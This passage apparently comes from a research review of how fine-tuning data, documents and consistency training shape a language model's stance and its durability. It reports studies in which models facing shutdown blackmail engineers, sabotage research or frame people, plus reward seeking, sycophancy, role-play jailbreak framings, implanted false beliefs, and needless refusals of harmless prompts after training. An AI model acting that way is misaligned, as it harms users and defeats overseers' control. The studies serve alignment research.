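*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that only show the right behaviour with answers that also give reasons for it. It tested for agentic misalignment, which means harmful actions by a model that works on its own with tools such as email. In one test, the model learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. In the other two, it has an opportunity to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The tests measure actions rather than conversational stance, but they show whether a lesson from examples holds in an unfamiliar situation.

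Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over the three tests. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though the training examples were close to the tests.

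For the next datasets, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote its answers. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained the model on the answers alone, which reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

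In two published excerpts, both assistants refuse to sabotage a rival system. The one without the instruction mostly analyses its practical goals and mentions its integrity briefly at the end. The one with the instruction explains that changing performance data would falsify records, objects that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and looks for a proper channel to raise the objection. This reasoning appears in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking.

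Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Another explanation, based on the loss function, may also be partly right. Claude wrote the first set of answers without special instructions, so it already gave them a fairly high probability, and training on them changed the model little. It wrote the second set with an instruction, and would have been less likely to write those answers without it, so training on them changed the model more.

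Misbehaviour fell further when, during training, the researchers put before the well-behaved answers a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing. This fits the second explanation, because such a prompt makes a good answer less probable. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train on answers that are just as improbable but contain no ethical reasoning.

The country-music and sports-team datasets also differed in whether their answers gave reasons, but neither that comparison nor this one changed the reasons alone.

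### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Another disadvantage of training on scenarios close to the test is that a good score may show only that the model has learned to handle such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset that looks quite different. In each conversation, the assistant advises a user who has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In the tests, the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act.

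In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explaining that the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for the consequences. It then suggests automating only defensive measures that are easy to reverse, and making the approval process faster.

The table compares the datasets. The figure for the full advice set follows from the researchers' statement that its final step reduced misbehaviour 19-fold.

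| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Correct refusals close to the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of refusals with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, prompts not rewritten | not reported | 2% |
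| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | not reported | 19% |

The advice set matched the larger set of refusals with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also did better on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but did not improve results on such assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of this kind, reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

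The last two rows of the table come from removing one step at a time from the procedure that generated the advice data:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Generate an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution.
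6. Give Claude the relevant section of the constitution and have it rewrite the answer to match.

Leaving out the fourth step made no clear difference, since 2% was within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth raised misbehaviour to 19%, not far below the rate for the untrained model. The first five steps already produced varied dilemmas and answers written with the constitution in mind, so variety in the users' problems was not enough to teach the policy.

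Exactly what the rewriting added is less clear. It may have improved the reasoning, removed advice that conflicted with the constitution, or made the answers less like Claude's usual ones. Kutasov and colleagues believe the advice data work because they teach ethical reasoning, but removing the whole rewriting step does not test that explanation separately from the others.

Misalignment spreads more readily within a task than within a topic, but in this experiment good conduct spread from giving advice in a chat to taking actions with tools. Examples of one task can be enough to shape behaviour in another when they teach a principle that applies to both.

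### Documents and stories about the model

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude came up with about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote documents for each. Some discussed the constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behave as it recommends. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

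Training on a large set of documents that emphasised such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another run, more than 300 million tokens of mixed documents reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. These experiments used about a hundred times as many tokens as the advice data, but they started from models without Anthropic's full assistant training, so they don't show that documents are less efficient.

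A story can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Many of these stories show an AI setting boundaries, coping with criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers think this emphasis on psychological health matters, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

To compare formats, the researchers turned the constitution documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models learned the facts of the constitution better from the documents, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use them mainly from conversations.

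These results seem to conflict with the ICML experiments on political stance, in which documents had narrower effects than conversations. The difference may come from what the documents were about. On the inference account, documents about Claude give direct evidence about the speaker whose answers the model will write, which articles about factory farming do not. Anthropic also trained its models on general chat data after the documents, which gave them practice in conversation.

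Li, Wichers and colleagues tested documents and conversations separately and together. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of being replaced can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about the spec, on single-turn conversations that followed it, or on both. In the tests, the model works as a company's email agent, comes across information that it may be replaced, and can take a harmful action to prevent this. Training on both reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without written reasoning, neither kind of training alone came close to these results. Training on conversations that included the model's reasoning, without documents first, left rates of 48% and 14% respectively.

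The documents also cut the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of conversation, though this doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so their advantage was largest when there were few examples. The comparison across dataset sizes had only one training run per setting.

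Explanations also affected how the models used rules. The researchers wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added many detailed subrules, which made it as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the short one. The two longer specs differed more from each other in how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

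| Spec used in training | Qwen2.5, rules twisted | Qwen3, rules twisted |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations of values | 2% | 0% |

By analogy, a developer who wants a model to disagree politely could supply examples of polite disagreement and also explain that flattery leaves users with false beliefs. The explanation could help in cases the examples omit, such as a user asking for praise of a bad business plan. Li, Wichers and colleagues did not test conversational manners such as polite disagreement.

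A developer also needs to know whether later training erases the effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning on harmlessness. All four had already trained on general chat and agentic data, and three had also trained on the constitution documents. Two of those three had further training on high-quality conversations, one on conversations about harmlessness and the other on conversations about the model's own values. The advantage from the documents and conversations persisted after the reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for a stance taught early, although the rewards in this test supported the same values as the documents.

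### Variety of topic, task, wording and format

Developers often recommend "diverse" data without saying what should vary. The table lists four kinds of variety, with examples from the market-friendly policy, and the closest test of each.

| What varies | Example for an economics stance | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Questions about tax, housing and trade | Nadaf's harmful data from four fields |
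| Task | Answering, summarising and criticising | Advice data tested on actions with tools |
| Wording | Blunt, hesitant and carelessly typed questions | Rewritten prompts in the advice data |
| Format | Chats, articles and prompts with tool definitions | Documents compared with chats, and varied system prompts |

The task row shows transfer from one task to another, not the effect of mixing several tasks in one dataset. The wording test is also indirect, because the rewriting changed the quality of the prompts as well as their wording. Claude, which rewrote the prompts for the advice data, was instructed to make users sound less formal, give less background and stop introducing themselves by name. The benefit of rewriting was too small to distinguish from chance. The final test also used scenarios very unlike the prompts, so the experiment does not show whether varied wording would help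 a policy carry over to simple paraphrases of the prompts.

The most direct test of varying the examples' format used reinforcement learning. Anthropic's basic safety exercises already covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the users' requests unchanged but wrote longer, more varied system prompts and added definitions of tools, which the model never needed. When these exercises were mixed into training, scores on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

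This gain makes sense if the model had learned to associate good behaviour with the look of an ordinary chat. Including tool definitions that a request doesn't need teaches the model to behave the same way whether or not tools are present. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result does not show which of them helped. Some of the new system prompts also described circumstances in which a harmful request might seem acceptable, which made the training examples harder as well as more varied.

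Kutasov and colleagues see all their results as evidence for diverse training, since documents, conversations and reinforcement learning each brought a further improvement. But a model that goes through all three also receives more training. A firmer test would keep the number of examples and the quality of the answers fixed and change one kind of variety at a time. For the economics stance, a developer could compare training on 200 questions of one type about tax, 200 questions of the same type about many subjects, and 200 examples about many subjects that also include summaries and critiques.

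### When variety widens unwanted spread

Varied examples can make a bad lesson more general too. On the inference account, training data are evidence about the speaker, so bad advice in four unrelated fields suggests a bad adviser more strongly than the same amount of bad advice in one. But on the accumulation account, broad generalisation is only a by-product of weight changes, so dividing the data among fields should weaken the effect of each field's examples.

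Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed 230,447 tokens of bad data across medicine, finance, sport and code. The main measure was how much the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose, in nats (natural-log units). Many side effects of training can raise this measure, so Nadaf compared the mixture with two controls. The first was the sum of four LoRA adapters, each trained on one field's share of the data. The second was a mixture of harmless data with the same size and spread.

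| Training | Rise for misaligned answers (nats) |
|---|---|
| Bad data from four fields, trained together | 128.2 |
| Four bad-data adapters, trained separately and added | 115.6 |
| Harmless data from four fields, trained together | 115.2 |

The mixture of bad data had the largest effect, as the inference account predicts, but it exceeded the controls by only about a tenth of the total, well below the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for a substantial effect. On a measure that also accounts for changes in the probability of good answers, the bad mixture scored lower than the combined adapters but still higher than the harmless mixture.

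A judge found 26.9% of the models' written answers misaligned after training on all four fields and an average of 15.4% after training on one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). Training on code and finance alone gave a higher rate, 41.0%. The harmless mixture gave 1.0%, so variety by itself did not cause misalignment. The experiment is at most weak evidence that training on varied bad data generalises further than training on uniform bad data.

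Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, suggests the same conclusion through a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and producing it.

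As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a developer rewards 1,000 answers during training. If all the training takes place in one environment, a habit that works only there can receive all 1,000 rewards, and so can a general strategy. If the developer divides the training evenly among 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can receive only ten rewards, while a general strategy that works in all of them can still receive 1,000. The general strategy therefore gains an advantage, even if it was rare at first.

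*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line when initial likelihood and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

For conversational stance, the general strategy a model learns might be to write whatever the judge likes. If a developer rewards balanced answers on many subjects, the model could learn to be balanced or learn to recognise the judge's taste. Adding subjects would not distinguish these two outcomes if the same judge scored all the answers. Using different judges, or questions on which the judge is known to be wrong, could show which one the model learned.

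It is uncertain how often reinforcement learning produces such a strategy. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it can make a model side more with its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the replication compared these stages. It did not compare training that differed in variety, so it does not test the prediction about variety.

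Variety can also help good behaviour spread. OpenAI reports that the improvements from reinforcement learning on beneficial behaviour extended beyond the training domains. Whether variety is a safeguard or a danger therefore depends on which policy the varied examples have in common.

### Character training that stays narrow

Anthropic's experience with its own models is less encouraging than the advice experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarises one company's experience rather than a controlled result, but it comes seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and concerns the same family of models.

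*Teaching Claude Why* describes an example of such narrowness. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. It still behaved poorly under its own name, but some of what it had learned in safety training evidently depended on being called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar role partly falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction.

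Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5 and in models trained on high-quality conversations about values. A model can describe the intended character accurately without fully answering as that character. This is a risk for developers who give an assistant a new name or persona, because most of the examples may show the stance under only one name.

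Other incentives can also outweigh a trained character. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that much misbehaviour comes from rewarding models on tasks that are hard to check, and that character training does not overcome this effect in practice. Kutasov and colleagues tested their models after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, and say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

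Character training can generalise narrowly even though unwanted effects of fine-tuning spread widely, partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. A developer who trains a character wants it to appear in nearly every relevant conversation, so failures under another name or in a new kind of task count against it. Researchers studying spillover count even a small average shift on an untrained topic as spread. The market-friendly model's shift on political topics is a serious side effect for someone who wanted to change only its economic views, but a shift of that size can leave many individual answers nearly unchanged.

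## Whether the stance holds under rewording and adversarial framing

A developer cannot control how users will word the questions covered in training. Some users will also object to the answer or tell the model to drop its character. Adversarial framing is wording or context meant to make a model abandon its trained stance. Changes made without that intent can also weaken the effect of training, as when Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under an unfamiliar name.

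### Rewording the question

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a test of rewording on models trained with harmful data. Li and colleagues took the eight standard questions about misalignment and added 200 different endings, each made of one or a few random tokens, that left the meaning almost unchanged. For each variant, they sampled 30 answers from the fine-tuned model and averaged a judge's harmfulness scores, which run from 0 to 100.

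Scores varied widely between variants of the same question. The spread, averaged over the eight questions, was 51.5 points for a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice. Among models trained on insecure code, it was 58.7 points for Olmo, 69.8 for Qwen3.5 and 74.1 for Gemma. Testing only one wording could give a badly misleading impression of any of these models.

If the spread is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring variants, part of it is due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of individual answers to one question have a standard deviation of 40 points. The mean of 30 answers then has a standard error of about 7 points, and the highest and lowest of 200 such means would typically be about 40 points apart even if the endings had no effect.

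The endings did have some effect, because a measure fitted on other prompts partly predicted which variants would score high. This measure was not the distance from the training data, which works well across prompts on different subjects but hardly at all across variants of one question. Li and colleagues instead fitted a direction *v* by regression on their 822 Chatbot Arena prompts, using the original model's activations and the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores. The prediction for a variant is

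$$\hat{s} = (x - \mu)\cdot v$$

where *x* is the original model's average activation over its answer and μ is the centre of the training data. Distance records only how far a prompt lies from the centre, while this formula also takes account of the direction in which it lies. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with harmfulness, including results for 100 paraphrases of the questions. The middle measure is a misalignment direction of the kind earlier researchers had extracted from fine-tuned models.

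| Model and training data | Change | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, medical advice | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
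| Qwen3.5, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

A useful distance measure would have a strongly negative correlation, while a useful direction would have a strongly positive one. Only the fitted direction worked in every case, though it worked less well on paraphrases than on added tokens. Li and colleagues give no spread for the paraphrases, so the range of 51 to 74 points does not estimate the effect of ordinary rewording.

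These experiments also measure a trait that nobody wanted, on questions unlike the training examples. An intended stance might vary less on the kind of question it was trained for. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, came closer to testing an intended policy. They trained GPT-3.5 to keep its answer to a multiple-choice question when the user suggests a different one, then checked whether it also gave steadier answers to reworded questions. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the researchers measured the disagreement among the ten answers by their entropy,

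$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where *p*ₐ is the share of paraphrases that received answer *a*. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, an eight-to-two split gives 0.72, and an even split between two answers gives 1. The original GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits. The trained model averaged 1.10, and so did a control trained on its own answers to ordinary questions. GPT-4 averaged 0.76, so the task left room for improvement. Learning to disregard a user's suggestion therefore did not make the model less sensitive to wording.

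### Telling a trained character to stop

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested whether models keep a trained character when users tell them to drop it. They trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas:

- sarcastic, humorous, nonchalant and impulsive
- remorseful, sycophantic and loving
- mathematical and poetic
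- "flourishing", which tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first
- misaligned, which hides harm in seemingly helpful advice

For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease the user gently.

The first stage of training was direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in front of it, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The training then favoured the larger model's in-character answer *y*⁺ over the small model's ordinary answer *y*⁻. In its standard form, the loss is

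$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where *p*₀ is the model before training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference. The prompts combined the general questions from *LIMA* with new ones chosen to bring out the persona, and the new ones greatly reduced the number of examples needed.

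In the second stage, the partly trained model wrote its own training data. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten requests for self-reflection, such as writing a biography of itself or a letter to an earlier version. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on these 12,000 transcripts, hoping it would fill in details of the character that the constitution left out.

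To test the result, Maiya and colleagues took 500 new prompts and added one of eight instructions to each. Two instructions tell the model to stop role-playing, one tells it to answer in whatever way feels most like itself, and one tells it to ignore earlier instructions about style. Of the other four, one tells it to use no conversational style, two tell it to use a neutral tone, and one tells it to respond as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant would.

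The researchers compared character training with two methods that leave the weights alone. One puts the constitution in a system prompt, and the other steers the model along a persona direction. A small classifier then tried to identify the persona behind each answer. Its score, F1, combines precision *P* (the share of answers assigned to a persona that really came from it) with recall *R* (the share of a persona's answers that the classifier recognised):

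$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

System prompts were particularly fragile, and the added instructions often returned the model to an ordinary assistant's manner. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character training had the best average across the three models, and its two stages together worked better than the first alone.

Part of this advantage follows from the design of the test. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions about style directly cancels a system prompt, but a fine-tuned model has no such prompt to ignore. This is a benefit of training, but it does not show that the model would keep its stance when a user argues with it. Some of the test's instructions are also reasonable requests. A user who asks a sarcastic assistant for a neutral answer may want one, but the test counts it as a success when the model stays sarcastic. Before using such a score,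 a developer would have to decide which parts of a stance users may switch off.

A second test used conversation history instead of an instruction. The original model answered the first message in its usual manner, and the fine-tuned model then replied to "Tell me more". This tested whether the earlier answer would lead the fine-tuned model to continue out of character. The table gives the F1 scores for the fine-tuned model's replies.

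| Model | After preference training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped, but the comparison does not show why. It added about 8 million tokens of training, and no control model was trained on the same amount of other data. It also introduced multi-turn conversations, whereas each example in the first stage had a single question and answer. Practice at staying in character over a long conversation might explain the gain just as well as self-reflection.

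Classifier scores are also a limited measure of character. The classifier must choose among the 11 personas and has no category for an ordinary assistant, so an F1 score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the answers were in character. It learned from answers by all four versions of each model, and it may recognise characteristic words instead of values. A model could stop telling users hard truths but keep the flourishing persona's vocabulary, and the score might not change. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters.

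Another of their measures depends less on recognising a style. They told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had chosen, and had a judge identify the choice. They used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also became less likely to choose traits opposed to their new character, even though the constitution did not mention those traits. This is good evidence of a broad change in default manner, but the test does not measure whether the change holds under adversarial pressure.

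The durability did not come from exaggerating the character. A judge found the character-trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers also report that the training had little effect on general ability, except with the misaligned persona. In their results, however, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. Llama and Gemma showed no comparable loss with the loving persona. As with the warm models, a developer should check factual accuracy separately from manner.

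### Pressure from the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a more common failure than breaking character, because a user can cause it just by stating a view. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train it away in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They built true and false claims from 17 public language datasets, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the training answer gave the correct verdict regardless. Since the professor's opinion was unrelated to the truth, following it did not help the model reduce its loss.

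The researchers started from 100,000 such examples and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion weights. The training data asked only about claims with a correct answer, but the trained models also repeated the user's view on politics and philosophy 4.7% to 10% less often. The effect on simple arithmetic was much larger. Before this training, the models rejected absurd sums unless the user endorsed them. Afterwards, the smallest model always agreed with the false sums, but the others rejected nearly all of them, even when the user endorsed them.

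Wei and colleagues found that they first had to remove from the training data any claims the model could not judge correctly when no user opinion was given. If a model does not know whether a claim is true, the correct label looks random, and the model may learn to answer at random whenever a user expresses a view. One 62-billion-parameter model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the sums when all such claims were removed, but behaved erratically when none were.

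Training and test prompts shared a format, so the experiment provides little evidence about other ways of expressing an opinion. The arithmetic test also contained only false sums, so a model that had learned to contradict users would have passed it.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Chua and colleagues' method, bias-augmented consistency training, does not need correct answers. It turns a question into a training example in three steps:

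1. Ask the model the plain question and record its answer, *y*.
2. Add a misleading cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Train the model to give *y* in reply to the question with the cue.

If the model answers the plain question wrongly, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present. The method therefore teaches the model only to ignore the cue. It also avoids the difficulty Wei and colleagues had, because the target never depends on knowledge the model lacks.

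Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs with one type of cue, an answer suggested by the user, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions. They then tested it on new question sets and eight other types of cue. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the share of answers that followed it, except for "Are you sure?" and the order of options, where it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control had further training on its own answers to plain questions.

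| Cue | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact mentions an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black squares marked earlier right answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Model's turn already contains a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Outcomes of past bets suggest the wrong choice | 34 | 33 | 25 |
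| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two options change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced the effect of the others by 37% on average. Judging by the control, about 5 of the 16 points came from further training alone. The results are fairly reliable by the standards of this field, since each is an average over eight training runs.

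The transfer was uneven. The model became much better at withstanding a bare "Are you sure?", but an argument for the wrong answer still influenced it nearly as much as before. This matters for stance because someone who disagrees with a market-friendly answer is likely to give reasons. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas most of the other cues draw it towards a particular option. Bias from the order of options may have been hard to reduce because the order adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

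Varying the wording of the cue made a large difference. The researchers trained on 64 GPT-4 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, included a negated version, and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. Training on a single version instead reduced the effect of untrained cues by only 20% on average. Developers often recommend varied wording, and this is one of the few direct tests of it. The number of examples seemed to matter less, since 2,000 pairs mixed into 100,000 training examples reduced the effect of untrained cues by 34%.

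A model that learns to ignore users' suggestions might also ignore their instructions. The ordinary instructions in the training data seem to have largely prevented this, since the fine-tuned model scored 8.41 on a general test of instruction-following and the original scored 8.35. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

### Consistent answers and consistent activations

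Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They also introduced a version that trains activations instead of answers. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_\theta^{t,l}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h_0^{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the residual stream at token *t* and layer *l* for the question with or without the cue, and *h*₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. By the time the model starts to answer, its internal state should be close to what it would have been without the cue.

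The comparison included two other kinds of training. Preference training favoured the model's answer to the plain question over its answer to the question with the cue. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning used answers GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier study. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Original | Consistent answers | Consistent activations | Preference training | GPT-3.5's answers |
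|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

Both forms of consistency training helped every model, though Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, improved only slightly. Preference training worked best on the smallest model and made Gemini worse. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's answers also lowered its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after training on its own answers. A capable model trained on examples from a much weaker one can learn the weaker model's mistakes along with the intended policy.

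These test questions were new, but the cue was again a suggested answer, so the results add little about transfer to unfamiliar cues. Irpan and colleagues used a wider range of framings in a second experiment, on harmful requests. They took requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when the request was placed inside a role-play or among distracting text, and trained it to refuse both versions. Training on between 830 and 1,330 examples cut the success rate of such framings against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The test sets mixed framings from the training data with new ones, and the researchers did not score the two groups separately, so it is unknown how far the resistance extends to new framings.

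The training that produced this resistance also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On two sets of harmless prompts that merely look harmful, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% and from 98.1% to 73.1%. With training on activations, the model still answered 95.2% of the second set, but adversarial framings succeeded at rates of 52.2% and 24.0%. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be lower. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would fix the needless refusals, but they did not test this.

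Consistency training is appropriate for a stance only when the text added to the prompt is irrelevant to the answer. A developer could train a market-friendly model to give the same answer about taxation whether or not the user mentions being a socialist. But if the user points out a factual error, the answer should change, and training on examples where it never does would teach the model to be stubborn. If a user tells a warm assistant that they are grieving, the assistant should change its tone but not the facts it gives.

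### Beliefs under challenge

Some stances depend on factual beliefs, and a model that gives up the belief may give up the stance too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and then tried to argue the model out of them. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One of intermediate difficulty was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

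The researchers compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that Claude wrote for each fact. The second was AlphaEdit, a model-editing technique that directly changes the weights linking a subject to a fact about it. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning on 40,000 generated articles and other texts that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

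After an ordinary open question had established the starting point, the model faced three kinds of challenge:

- a system prompt telling it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles
- a request to find the errors in a text that assumes the implanted fact
- a debate of four turns in which Claude pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth

Beliefs from training on documents survived all three tests on most facts, and the model often tried to persuade Claude in return. Beliefs from system prompts often collapsed, although the prompted model had readily used the false facts in ordinary tasks. Editing performed poorly throughout. A developer who tested only cooperative questions would have concluded that prompting worked about as well as training on documents.

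The obvious falsehoods held up less well, even with training on documents. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a false fact explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. By analogy, a stance that conflicts with much of what a model already represents as true may be harder to make durable, however many examples are used.

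Longer reasoning did not undo the training either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but the amount of thinking made almost no difference. The model rarely reversed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning. This result may not hold for more capable models, which might reason better about contradictions.

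Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probe classified most implanted facts as true after either prompting or document training, except for the most obvious falsehoods. It therefore did not detect the difference that appeared in the debates, so a developer could not use such a probe in place of behavioural tests.

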